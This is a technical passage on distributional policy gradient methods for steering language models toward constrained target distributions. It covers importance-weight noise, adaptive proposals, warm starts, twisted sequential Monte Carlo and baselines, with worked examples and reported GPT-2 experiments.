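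DPG adds a trap of its own. Khalifa and colleagues track training by estimating the forward KL itself, using

KL(p‖π_θ) = −log Z + (1/Z) · Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · log(P(x)/π_θ(x))

with Z estimated from the same kind of weighted samples. Apply this to the top-p example, with a policy that always outputs AB. Only AB has a positive weight, so the estimate of Z is 0.06 instead of 0.10. The sum comes to 0.06 × log 0.06, and the estimated KL is −log 0.06 + log 0.06 = 0. The true KL is infinite. By this measure training has finished perfectly, with 40% of the target missing.

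The error can be detected with a second estimate of Z from a different proposal. For a filter, this can be the fraction of unrestricted samples from the base model that pass. Here that fraction is 0.10, compared with the estimate of 0.06 from the top-p proposal, which shows that the top-p proposal misses some sequences that pass the filter. The check works less well for filters that very few samples pass, because the pass rate is then hard to measure.

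### What recent measurements add

Since 2025, instability from importance weights has become a major topic in reinforcement learning for language models. Most of this work concerns a ratio other than P(x)/q(x), so it applies only partly to DPG.

Reinforcement learning systems typically generate a large batch of text and then make several updates with it, so the policy being trained soon differs from the one that wrote the text. To correct for this, they weight the text by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team computes this ratio for whole responses. The team found that changes in the probabilities of a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, so they take its n-th root, where n is the number of tokens in the response, and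 limit the result to between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

Those limits apply to the average per token, so they still allow a large ratio over a long response. A 10,000-token response at the upper limit has a raw ratio of 1.0004¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 55. Differences too small to notice in any single token can therefore produce very unequal weights for long texts, whichever two distributions the ratio compares.

The n-th root remedy is harder to apply to on-policy DPG. Suppose a run has reached the target exactly, with Z = 0.01. Every accepted text then has the weight 0.01, and the average update is zero, as it should be. If each weight is replaced by its n-th root, where n is the number of tokens, a 10-token text has the weight 0.63 and a 100-token text has the weight 0.95, so training would move away from the target and toward longer texts.

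Training may also work without the new-to-old ratio. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of the Qwen team's algorithm with and without the ratio on a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The learning curves mostly overlapped, probably because the limits on how far the policy may move keep training stable. DPG can't drop its weights, because without them the policy would learn to imitate the proposal.

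Another line of work studies numerical mismatch. Developers often generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with separate training software, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary systems with one that removes the difference, and found that the mismatch alone can destabilize training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the problem is particularly severe in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. This may be because small numerical changes can switch which experts the model uses. Zheng and colleagues also found that, in a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, a single update changed about 10% of the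 experts active for the same text.

This finding applies directly to DPG, because q(x) has to be the probability under the software that produced the text. If the training software recomputes it with independent random errors of 1% per token, the weight of a 1,000-token text is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is about 21,000. Recording the probabilities during sampling avoids this error in the denominator.

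*Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, rather than staying fixed like a rounding error. A sudden rise in average response length is an early warning, and lowering the learning rate when it appears stabilized the runs. The same signal may be useful in DPG, since longer texts involve multiplying more ratios, but that is an extrapolation from ordinary reinforcement learning. A method listed in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scales the learning rate by the effective sample size. This method transfers to DPG more naturally, because a batch equivalent to only three direct samples justifies a smaller step regardless of what the weights are used for. However, the effective sample size doesn't account for texts that the proposal never produces.

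### Failures that better weights would not fix

A policy can fall short of its target even when the weights are perfect. Training a policy on exact samples from p, which need no weights, shows how much of the shortfall is not due to weight noise. Weight noise did little harm in Parshakova and colleagues' experiments with 30-bit strings. The cross-entropy of the DPG policy was on average between 0.4% and 1.9% higher than that of the policy trained on exact samples, depending on the amount of data, and the DPG policy's strings contained the motif somewhat more often.

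Khalifa and colleagues ran an experiment with real text in which exact samples were not enough. They generated a million texts with GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing". They set aside 500 for validation and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the rest in the ordinary way. At the lowest validation loss, only 56% of the model's outputs contained "amazing". Further training raised both this percentage and the validation loss, which means the model was beginning to memorize its training texts.

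The validation loss is not very sensitive to the missing 44%. A model that includes the word 56% of the time and otherwise matches the target has a forward KL of −log 0.56, or about 0.58 for a whole text. Over a text of 40 tokens, that is less than 0.015 per token, so a little memorization elsewhere can outweigh the benefit of including the word more often. The task is also awkward for a model that writes from left to right. The word can go almost anywhere, but if it hasn't appeared by the end, the model has to force it in.

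Khalifa and colleagues take the result as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. They may be right, but the experiment used only about 4,100 training texts, so a shortage of data could also explain the result. Their DPG runs, which are less prone to memorization, also hadn't reached 100% on average after 30,000 steps, although the percentage was still rising. Given the supervised result, noisy weights were probably not the whole explanation.

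Zhao and colleagues report a larger gap in a setting without weight noise. They trained a model to write 15 tokens that lead naturally into a given 10-token continuation. Exact samples are easy to get in this setting, because the base model can write 25 tokens and the last 10 can serve as the given continuation. DPG trained on these samples did better than every other method they compared, but its average forward KL was still 4.90. More accurate weights could not have lowered it, because the samples already came from the target.

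Cryptographic filters are the extreme case, because a program can check them but no practical policy can imitate them. Khalifa and colleagues mention a filter that computes a hash of each sentence (a number that changes unpredictably with any edit) and accepts about half of all sentences. This target is easy by every measure of weight variance. With the base model as proposal, Z is 0.5, the variance is 1, the forward KL is 0.69, and finding an accepted sentence takes two draws on average. But to write only accepted sentences, the policy would have to work out the hash while choosing its last few words. Accepted sentences share no visible feature that could guide it, so training would probably leave the pass rate near 50%.

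## Updating the proposal as the policy improves

The policy becomes a better proposal during training because more of its samples pass the filter than the base model's do. Khalifa and colleagues introduced KL-adaptive DPG, which samples from a frozen copy of the policy, like the off-policy algorithm of 2019. It replaces the copy with the current policy only when the current policy is closer to the target, as measured by estimated forward KL.

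Suppose that training in the four-sequence example has brought the policy to (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) for AA, AB, BA and BB. Using this policy as the proposal in place of the base model makes every sample more useful:

| | q = base model | q = new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that pass | 10% | 50% |
| KL(p‖q) | log 10 ≈ 2.30 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Normalized weight of an accepted sample | 10 | 2 |
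| Variance of the normalized weights | 9 | 1 |
| Direct samples that 100 weighted samples are worth | 10 | 50 |

### One round of training

The policy and the proposal both start as copies of the base model. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw K sequences from q and compute the weight w = P(x)/q(x) of each.
2. Update the policy with the weighted gradients, as in ordinary DPG.
3. Average the K weights to estimate Z, and combine the result with the estimates from all earlier rounds in a running average.
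4. Use the same samples to estimate KL(p‖π_θ) and KL(p‖q).
5. If KL(p‖π_θ) is smaller, copy the policy into q. Otherwise keep the old q. The policy continues training from where it is in either case.

Khalifa and colleagues set K to 20,480, which is ten batches of 2,048, so the algorithm considered a replacement after every ten updates.

The running average in step 3 can combine estimates made with different proposals because the average weight equals Z whatever the proposal is. However, it counts all rounds equally, even though later rounds are usually more accurate. In the example, one round with the new proposal gives as accurate an estimate of Z as nine rounds with the base model.

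Step 4 estimates the policy's forward KL as before, as −log Z plus a weighted average of log(P(x)/π_θ(x)), with the running average as Z. The estimate for the proposal replaces π_θ(x) with q(x) inside the logarithm. Both estimates use the same weights because all the samples come from q.

If 100 draws from the base model match its probabilities exactly, ten are accepted, each with weight 1, so the estimate of Z is 0.10. For the base model, P(x)/q(x) is 1 for every accepted sequence and its logarithm is 0, so the estimated KL divergence from the target is −log 0.10, or 2.30. For the policy, P(x)/π_θ(x) is 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 for AB, and also 0.2 for BA and BB, so the estimated divergence is −log 0.10 + log 0.2, or 0.69. The policy becomes the new proposal because its estimated divergence is lower.

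### The decision does not depend on Z

Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the −log Z term:

KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖π_θ) ≈ (1/KZ) · Σ w · log(π_θ(x)/q(x))

The remaining Z is positive and only rescales the difference, so the decision depends only on the sign of Σ w · log(π_θ(x)/q(x)), summed over the K samples. In the example, this sum is 10 × log 5, or about 16. A bad running average of Z makes the reported divergences wrong, which matters for monitoring the run, but it cannot affect when the proposal changes.

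This leaves a comparison of log-likelihoods, in which the policy replaces q if it gives the weighted samples a higher average log-probability than q does. Parshakova and colleagues made essentially the same comparison in 2019, but they had fitted P(x) to a dataset and so could use a held-out set of real strings, which needed no weights. Someone who wants GPT-2 to write about vampires, or half of all biographies to be about women, usually has only a formula for P(x), so the 2021 algorithm uses weighted samples instead of held-out data.

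Khalifa and colleagues also tried total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p(x) − π_θ(x)| over all sequences. The estimate compares π_θ(x) with P(x)/Z for each sample, so Z does not cancel, and an error in Z can change whether the policy replaces the proposal. Their released code offers both criteria, of which the paper uses KL, and a setting for the number of policy updates between tests.

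A lower KL does not guarantee less noise. Suppose the policy's probabilities are now (0.5, 0.35, 0.149, 0.001), so it produces AB and BA more often than the base model does but almost never produces BB. Its forward KL is 0.99, compared with 2.30 for the base model, so it passes the test and replaces the base model as the proposal. But the normalized weight of BB is now 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the variance of the weights rises from 9 to 10.6. With a filter target, replacing the base model yields more accepted texts, but their weights are no longer equal. Khalifa and colleagues tried two measures for judging a proposal because they knew of no obviously best one.

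### Training and testing on the same samples

In the published pseudocode, the test uses the same K samples that have just trained the policy. These updates raise the weighted log-probability of those samples, which is the quantity the test compares. Just after a replacement, the policy and the proposal are identical and the test's sum is zero, so almost any progress on the current samples makes it positive, even if the policy has only overfit to them.

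The four-sequence example shows how this can go wrong. Let the policy and the proposal both equal the target, so that no improvement is possible, and suppose that a small round of ten samples contains seven AB, three BA and no BB. Training on it might move the policy to 63% AB, 30% BA and 7% BB. All ten weights are equal, so only the log ratios matter:

7 × log(0.63/0.6) + 3 × log(0.3/0.3) ≈ +0.34

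The sum is positive, and a worse proposal replaces a perfect one. On ten fresh samples in the correct proportions, the sum would be

6 × log(0.63/0.6) + 3 × log(0.3/0.3) + 1 × log(0.07/0.1) ≈ −0.06

and the old proposal would stay.

Such accidents matter little if many of the 20,480 samples in a round pass the filter. In the first round for the word "US", about 143 do. For "Vampire", which appears in about 9 of every 100,000 GPT-2 samples, the expected number is about two. A policy that has just trained on two texts will almost certainly give them a higher probability than before, so the test gives little evidence of whether the policy has improved on other texts about vampires.

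Scoring each batch before training on it removes the problem. Naver's *disco*, a 2023 library for this family of algorithms, does this in its training code (Naver Labs Europe, *Source code for tuners.tuner*), which computes the policy's probabilities for a new batch and adds them to the divergence estimates before updating the parameters. By default, it averages the estimates over 16 updates before deciding whether to replace the proposal. This introduces a small bias in the opposite direction, because the average includes older and usually worse versions of the policy. The bias slightly delays replacing the proposal, which seems a much smaller problem than replacing it based on data the policy has already trained on.

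The library applies the test only if the user supplies a separate proposal. Otherwise it samples from the current policy, which avoids keeping a second copy of the model. Kruszewski and colleagues made the same choice in 2025.

### Rounds in which nothing passes

When the required word is "Vampire", there is a 16% chance that none of the 20,480 samples in the first round contains it. If that happens, all the weights are zero, so the gradient is zero too.

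If an earlier round produced an accepted sample, the running average of Z is positive, and both divergence estimates equal −log Z. The test requires the policy to be strictly better, so a tie leaves the proposal unchanged. If no sample has ever passed, the estimate of Z is zero, and the formulas require taking the logarithm of zero and dividing by zero. In most numerical software, this produces an undefined value and any comparison with it is false, so the proposal again stays unchanged. Naver Labs Europe handles this case by skipping both the gradient and the divergence estimates until the estimate of Z is positive.

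Keeping the old proposal is sensible when there is no evidence either way. But if the filter is so strict that in practice no sample from the base model passes it, neither the policy nor the proposal will change. Adaptation can only increase the number of successes once there are some, so such a run has to start from a better proposal than the base model.

### The experiment on rare words

To find out how much adapting the proposal helps, Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include the word "US" (which appears in roughly one in 100 of its original samples), "Paris" (one in 1,000) or "Vampire" (one in 10,000). For each word, they compared three versions of DPG. One used KL to decide when to replace the proposal, one used total variation, and one kept the base model as the proposal throughout. Each version ran for 10,000 updates with three random seeds.

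Both adaptive versions converged at about the same rate, much faster than the fixed one. Their advantage was larger for rarer words.

A likely reason is that the base model produces few accepted texts when the required word is rare. At the paper's batch size of 2,048, it produces about 14 texts with "US" per batch, one with "Paris" and 0.2 with "Vampire". About 83% of the "Vampire" batches therefore contain no accepted text, and 10,000 updates yield only about 1,800. Once an adaptive run has a proposal that uses the word in 10% of its texts, a single batch contains about 200 accepted texts. Each better proposal also supplies more accepted texts for training the next, so the gains compound.

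The experiment is good evidence for updating the proposal, but weaker evidence for testing the policy before each update. Khalifa and colleagues did not include a version that copied the policy into q every ten updates without a test. If the policy nearly always passes the test on reused samples, such a version would have behaved almost identically to the tested one. That would also explain why the choice between KL and total variation made so little difference.

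### How close the trained models came

The main experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Seventeen of these experiments had filter targets: nine single words, four lists of topic words and four classifiers, such as one for clickbait. Training took up to 72 hours on two graphics processors. The training length is 30,000 steps in the paper's main text but 3,000 in the appendix, so it is hard to judge how much further the models might have improved.

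Across these experiments, REINFORCE satisfied the filters soonest but collapsed into repetitive text. PPO (a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update) with a KL penalty satisfied them slightly more often than DPG, but its training was less stable and its samples were less varied.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared DPG with two other ways of controlling sentiment. PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations during generation, and CTRL, a model about 14 times larger, is steered by special codes placed before the text. Each method continued a few short openings, such as "The pizza", for 500 continuations in all. When the goal was positive text, 56% of the DPG model's continuations were positive, compared with 52% for PPLM and 28% for CTRL. With a lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repetition, CTRL reached 78%. The DPG model's text was also much more predictable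 to a small GPT-2 model, which Khalifa and colleagues treat as a sign of fluency. That measure favours DPG, since its policy started as a small GPT-2 and its target is the distribution closest to that model.

For the biography experiments, Khalifa and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They judged whether a generated biography was about a woman by the share of its pronouns that were female, and identified professions from word lists. The science list has ten words, including "philosopher" and "student".

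With 50% women as the only goal, the share rose from 7.4% to 36.7%. Another run had four goals at once. Art rose from 10.9% to 31.6% and science from 1.5% to 20.1%, both against a desired 40%, while sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both against a desired 10%. Four further runs required every biography to come from one profession and half to be about women:

| Required profession | Share before training | Share after (desired: 100%) | Women after (desired: 50%) |
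|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business and politics | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Elsahar and colleagues suggest that satisfying the constraints and staying close to the original model may be competing objectives. They do compete, but this doesn't explain the shortfall, because p is the distribution closest to the base model among those that meet the constraints exactly. A policy that matched p would reach 50% women, so the shortfall must come from imperfect training, an error in the target itself or the way the percentages were measured.

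Noisy weights probably don't explain why the run with women as the only goal reached 36.7% women instead of 50%. Even with the base model as proposal, the weights needed to go from 7.4% to 50% have a variance of only about 2.6, so a batch of 2,048 samples is about as informative as 560 drawn directly from the target. The forward KL of the base model is 0.65 for a whole biography, compared with 9.7 for the word "amusing". At 36.7% women, the remaining imbalance contributes a forward KL of only 0.04. Training therefore removed about 94% of the original gender mismatch as measured by forward KL, which DPG minimizes, although the percentage of women still looks well short of the goal.

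The target may also have contained fewer than 50% women. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ, the feature weights, when the squared error in the feature averages fell below 0.01, which allows an error of 10 percentage points when there is a single feature. A search that began at the base model's 7.4% could therefore have stopped as soon as it reached 40%. The policy would then have come within about three points of its actual target. In the runs with a required profession, the same tolerance allows a target in which only 90% of the biographies have that profession.

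Khalifa and colleagues measured the base model's share of women using top-p sampling at 0.9, which leaves out unlikely tokens. DPG trains the model's full distribution, where the share of women may be different.

Rarity seems to matter more for the professions. The rarer a profession was before training, the lower its final share, although four professions with different word lists are not enough to establish a pattern. Science had a further disadvantage because λ was fitted on 20,000 samples from the base model. Only about 240 of these (1.2%) would have been science biographies, and about 18 of those would have been about women, if women were as rare there as elsewhere. The balance between men and women in that target therefore depended on very few texts, and replacing the proposal during training could not correct it because λ was fixed before training.

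## Proposals from outside the training loop

If the base model almost never passes the filter, the first accepted samples have to come from elsewhere. A developer can prompt the model, start from a policy trained on an easier target, or use a sampler that drops unpromising texts before finishing them. These methods can all leave the target unchanged, as long as P(x) still includes the original base model a(x) and the weights reflect how the samples were drawn.

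### Warm starts

The easiest way to get a text with the word "amazing" is to ask for one. Let a(x|prompt) be the base model's distribution after an instruction such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'". If this is the proposal, the weight is

a(x)b(x) / a(x|prompt)

The numerator leaves out the instruction because the target is text that the model would write without it, while the denominator includes the instruction because the samples were drawn with it.

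In the four-sequence example, suppose a prompted model gives AA, AB, BA and BB the probabilities 0.10, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05. Its samples pass the filter 90% of the time, but too many of them are AB. Weighting the accepted sequences AB, BA and BB by 0.075, 0.6 and 0.2 restores the target ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. A hundred samples from the prompted model are then about as informative as 41 drawn directly from the target, compared with 10 for a hundred samples from the base model. As with on-policy weights, the variance of these weights can be much larger for long texts, even if every text passes.

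Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use the prompted model only to initialize the policy. They draw 10,000 texts from it, keep those that satisfy the constraint, and fine-tune the unprompted base model on them, weighting each text equally. They then train the fine-tuned model with on-policy DPG, using the usual weight a(x)b(x)/π_θ(x) divided by a running estimate of Z. They call this method warm-start DPG.

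In the example, the unweighted stage would train the policy toward 89% AB and 5.6% each of BA and BB, and DPG would then correct the proportions. It can do so only because a(x) in the numerator is still the original model. Using the fine-tuned model there would make the skewed proportions the target.

Accepted samples from the unprompted base model don't have this skew, so supervised training on even a few of them starts the policy in the right direction without importance weights.

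### Rejecting the remaining failures

A trained policy still fails the filter occasionally. Kim and colleagues remove these failures when the model is in use, by drawing texts from the policy until one passes. If A is the policy's pass rate, the accepted texts have the distribution π′(x) = π_θ(x)b(x)/A, and the paper proves that

KL(p‖π_θ) = KL(p‖π′) − log A

The term −log A is the log of the average number of draws needed per accepted text, 1/A. KL(p‖π′) measures how far the distribution of accepted texts is from p. Neither term can be negative, so if the forward KL is small, both are small.

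Two policies from earlier show the difference. The policy with probabilities (0.30, 0.42, 0.21, 0.07) has a forward KL of 0.36, all of it from −log 0.7, so rejection yields exact samples from the target. The policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.35, 0.149, 0.001) has a forward KL of 0.99, of which −log 0.5 accounts for 0.69. The other 0.30 remains after rejection because BB makes up only 0.2% of the accepted texts instead of 10%.

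Rejecting some samples can also reduce this remaining error, but requires more draws. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts a text with probability min(1, p(x)/(βπ_θ(x))), which reduces the share of texts that the policy produces too often. A larger β gives a closer match but rejects more texts. Kim and colleagues tried it on a deliberately poor policy and halved the divergence with 1.36 times as many draws, while a Markov chain method needed ten times as many. They measured only the position of the required word in the text, so the true divergences may have been larger.

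### What the warm start gained

Kim and colleagues tested two filters. The first requires a 30-token text written by Google's Gemma-2B to include "amazing". The second applies to a GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories, which continues a gloomy two-sentence opening. A classifier must score the last sentence above 0.98 for positive emotion.

| | "Amazing" | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass rate | 0.23% | 0.5% |
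| Pass rate after training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
| Draws per accepted text, before and after | 435 and 2.4 | 200 and 3.3 |
| Similarity of texts from the target | 0.365 | 0.876 |
| Similarity of accepted texts, DPG | 0.372 | 0.868 |
| Similarity of accepted texts, prompting alone | 0.488 | 0.956 |

The similarity figures are averages over pairs of texts, so lower values mean more variety. Prompting raised the pass rate without any training, but the accepted texts were too alike. They also tended to use "amazing" near the beginning, whereas in the target distribution it can appear almost anywhere. The prompted stories turned cheerful too early.

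Supervised fine-tuning on accepted base-model samples improved at first and then levelled off. A budget of 800,000 draws for the "amazing" task yielded only about 1,840 training texts. Ordinary DPG started slowly but overtook supervised fine-tuning, and warm-start DPG was ahead of both throughout.

For "amazing", the accepted texts from warm-start DPG had a divergence of 0.63 from the target. If the same policy had the 41.6% pass rate, its total forward KL was about 1.5, down from 6.1 for the base model. Kim and colleagues also built a sampler that generates text normally but makes "amazing" the last token if it hasn't already appeared. Every text passes, but the divergence is 6.06, almost the same as the base model's.

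These results show that a warm start saves samples, but not that it enables learning where ordinary DPG would never get started, because ordinary DPG could learn both tasks unaided. A batch of 10,000 texts from Gemma-2B already contains about 23 with "amazing". The method also depends on the model's ability to follow the instruction, and prompting helped the smaller GPT-2 less. If the filter is a proof checker, for example, asking the model for a correct proof may not produce one.

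### Adding constraints one at a time

If a filter combines several requirements, the policy can learn them in stages. Suppose the four-sequence filter also requires the first token to be B. Only BA and BB now pass, with target probabilities of 75% and 25%. The base model's samples pass 4% of the time, while samples from a policy that has learned the original target pass 40% of the time, so that policy is a much better proposal for the new target.

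An appendix by Khalifa and colleagues shows that stages lead to the same target as imposing everything at once. Take the distribution closest to the base model that meets the old constraints, and then the distribution closest to that one that meets the old and new constraints together. The result is also the closest to the base model among all those that meet both. The proof resembles the one for perpendicular projections in geometry, where projecting a point onto a plane and then onto a line in that plane gives the same result as projecting straight onto the line. With p′ as the new target, the divergences in the example add up the way squared distances do:

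KL(p′‖a) = KL(p′‖p) + KL(p, a), or 3.22 = 0.92 + 2.30

where KL(p, a) is the forward KL from the old target to the base model.

The feature weights λ from the old target carry over directly to the new one only in special cases, such as when the features are independent, though the appendix omits this condition. Suppose that half of a model's biographies are about women, and that 10% of the women and 30% of the men are scientists. Multiplying the score of every scientist's biography by 4 brings scientists to 50%, but it lowers the share of women to 41%. The old λ is a good starting value, but it needs refitting along with the new weight.

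The theorem also assumes that the first stage reaches its target exactly, which a trained policy does not. For example, a policy with probabilities of 0.5 for AA, 0.35 for AB, just under 0.15 for BA and 0.00001 for BB has a forward KL of 1.45 from the original target, closer than the base model's 2.30. But BB makes up a quarter of the new target, and the policy's forward KL from the new target is 3.7, worse than the base model's 3.2. Khalifa and colleagues say that a formal proof for the trained policy is impossible. They expect that starting from it will usually help, but leave the experiments to others.

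The weights at the new stage are a(x)b₁(x)b₂(x)/q(x), where b₁ and b₂ are the two filters and q is the policy from the previous stage. Replacing a(x) with q(x) in the numerator would again build that policy's errors into the target.

### Judging texts before they are finished

Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel. After each token, it weights each partial text and draws a new set of partial texts in proportion to the weights. This step, called resampling, copies promising beginnings and drops unpromising ones.

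The weights come from a twist function ψ, which estimates the average score that a partial text will get if the base model finishes it. For a filter, this average is the probability that the finished text passes. In the four-sequence example, ψ(A) = 0.0625 and ψ(B) = 1. Suppose 100 draws of the first token from the base model give 96 A and 4 B. The A draws have a total weight of 96 × 0.0625 = 6 and the B draws have a total weight of 4 × 1 = 4, so resampling leaves about 60 texts that begin with A and 40 that begin with B, the same proportions as in the target.

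The base model then adds the second token. On average, the 60 texts that begin with A become 56.25 AA and 3.75 AB, and the 40 that begin with B become 30 BA and 10 BB. Each text's final weight is the filter's output divided by the twist already used, b(x)/ψ, which is 0 for AA, 1/0.0625 = 16 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB. The weighted totals are therefore 60 for AB, 30 for BA and 10 for BB, which are the correct proportions.

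The DPG gradient is an average of ∇log π_θ(x) under p, which we can estimate from these weighted texts. After resampling, the weights must cover only the steps since the last resampling. Applying the usual weight P(x)/q(x) to the whole text would count the first token's correction twice and give AB less than 9% of the total instead of 60%. The estimate of Z is the product of the average weights from all the steps, here 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

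An inaccurate twist makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change the target, because the final weight uses the true score. If ψ(A) were wrongly set to 0.5, about 92 of the 100 resampled texts would begin with A. The final weights would be 2 for AB and 1 each for BA and BB, which still gives a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1.

The twist can also guide the choice of each token. The sampler multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by ψ, rescales them to sum to 1, and draws from the result. This gives an ordinary proposal q that can be used without resampling, with the usual weight P(x)/q(x). When Zhao and colleagues estimated Z for their rare toxic stories, this twisted proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the base model, and resampling made little further difference.

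### How DPG compared with learned twists

Twists have to be learned, so Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of learning them, along with DPG and PPO. Their contrastive method raises ψ on samples from the target and lowers it on samples from the current twisted model. SIXO learns to distinguish target samples from base-model samples, FUDGE predicts the final verdict from a partial text, and soft Q-learning trains each twist to match the average of the twists one token later. The table gives the forward KL of the resulting proposals, where lower is better.

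| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| SIXO twists | 1.98 | 0.59 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.42 | 0.81 | 14.96 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |

The contrastive method and DPG were almost tied on toxic stories, and in reverse KL the difference was within the margin of error. The contrastive method was clearly better on reviews. DPG was clearly better at filling in text, the only one of these tasks with exact training samples from the target. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and contrastive twists when training must rely on weighted ones. This is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways, and the models were a 33-million-parameter story-writing model and a medium-sized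 GPT-2.

Later work gives the contrastive approach some support. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a proposal to find a model's rare bad outputs so that further training can suppress them. In preliminary tests, a modified contrastive loss did best among the mass-covering objectives tried. A graded target also worked better than one with a sharp cutoff.

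Twist learning has the same problem with rare successes as DPG. In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) made the toxic-story target harder by raising the classifier's probability to the tenth power, so rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of the base model's stories. They trained the base model on sequential Monte Carlo samples, learned new twists for the improved model, and repeated the process. To keep the target fixed, they multiplied the score by the ratio of the original model's probability to the improved model's. The improved model's probability cancels out, so the weight is again P(x)/q(x).

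The forward KL of the twisted proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round and 7.02 after two. However, the paper's rejection-sampling figures imply that the base model's forward KL was at most about 6.5. (This KL equals −log 0.0006, or 7.4, plus the average log score under the target, which is at most about −0.9 given a mean toxicity of 0.913.) If the measurements are comparable, all three twisted proposals were farther from the target than the untwisted base model. The samples still became more toxic with each round, probably because resampling made up for the weak proposal. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) warns that a poor twist can move a proposal away from the target.

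## Baselines that reduce gradient noise

Under the basic DPG update, a policy that has reached its target does not stay there. Suppose the four-sequence policy already produces 60% AB, 30% BA and 10% BB, and serves as its own proposal. Every sample then has the weight P(x)/π_θ(x) = 0.10, so each one raises the probability of its own sequence. These effects cancel on average, but a batch with more than 60% AB moves the policy off the target.

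A baseline can reduce this noise even though the samples already come from the target, which means a better proposal can't help. The baseline is a quantity that the algorithm subtracts from the weight without changing the average update. Korbak and colleagues added one to KL-adaptive DPG, the version that replaces its proposal only when the policy fits the target better. They called the result GDC++, after GDC (generation with distributional control), Khalifa and colleagues' name for their original framework.

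### Subtracting the average weight

In reinforcement learning, the usual baseline is the average reward. The average of the on-policy weight P(x)/π_θ(x) is Z for any policy that covers the target, so Korbak and colleagues subtract Z:

θ ← θ + α · [P(x)/π_θ(x) − Z] · ∇log π_θ(x)

The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because π_θ(x)∇log π_θ(x) = ∇π_θ(x), and the probabilities always sum to 1:

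Σ π_θ(x) · Z · ∇log π_θ(x) = Z · ∇Σ π_θ(x) = Z · ∇1 = 0

This proof works for any constant. The reason for choosing Z is that it centres the weights on zero.

When the samples come from a separate proposal, subtracting Z alone would be a mistake. The average of ∇log π_θ(x) under q is the direction that makes the policy imitate q, so subtracting Z times this average would push the policy away from its proposal. GDC++ subtracts Z·π_θ(x)/q(x) instead, and the factor π_θ(x)/q(x) restores the cancellation:

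Σ q(x) · Z · [π_θ(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x) = Z · ∇Σ π_θ(x) = 0

The full update is

θ ← θ + α · [P(x)/q(x) − Z·π_θ(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x)

The bracketed term equals Z·(p(x) − π_θ(x))/q(x). It is positive if the policy gives a sequence too little probability, negative if it gives too much, and zero if the probability is right. The update now lowers the probability of rejected samples, which have no effect in basic DPG.

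The baseline needs no extra samples, because the running average of Z that KL-adaptive DPG already keeps can serve as the baseline. Z does not depend on the policy, so this average stays usable throughout training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward changes with every update, so old estimates go out of date. An error in the estimate of Z is also fairly harmless, since a wrong constant changes the noise but not the average update.

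The centred weights can also be used to measure progress. Their average is always zero, but Korbak and colleagues show that their average absolute value, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance between policy and target. In the four-sequence example with on-policy sampling, the average absolute value is 0.18 for the base model and 0 when the policy matches the target.

### How much noise the baseline removes

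The effect is easiest to calculate for a policy with one logit per sequence, where each sequence's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. (The earlier worked update used next-token logits.) For a sampled sequence x, the derivative of log π_θ(x) is 1 − π_θ(x) with respect to the logit of x and −π_θ(y) with respect to the logit of every other sequence y. The table gives the variance of a single-sample gradient, summed over the four logits, when x is sampled from the policy.

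| Policy (AA, AB, BA, BB) | No baseline | Subtracting Z | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.160 | 0.128 | 20% |
| Partly trained (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) | 0.0145 | 0.0027 | 81% |
| Target (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.0054 | 0 | 100% |

Subtracting Z from the weights removes little of the noise when the policy is still the base model, because the weight of an accepted sequence falls only from 1 to 0.9. Once the policy matches the target, every weight equals Z, so the subtraction makes them all zero and the policy doesn't change.

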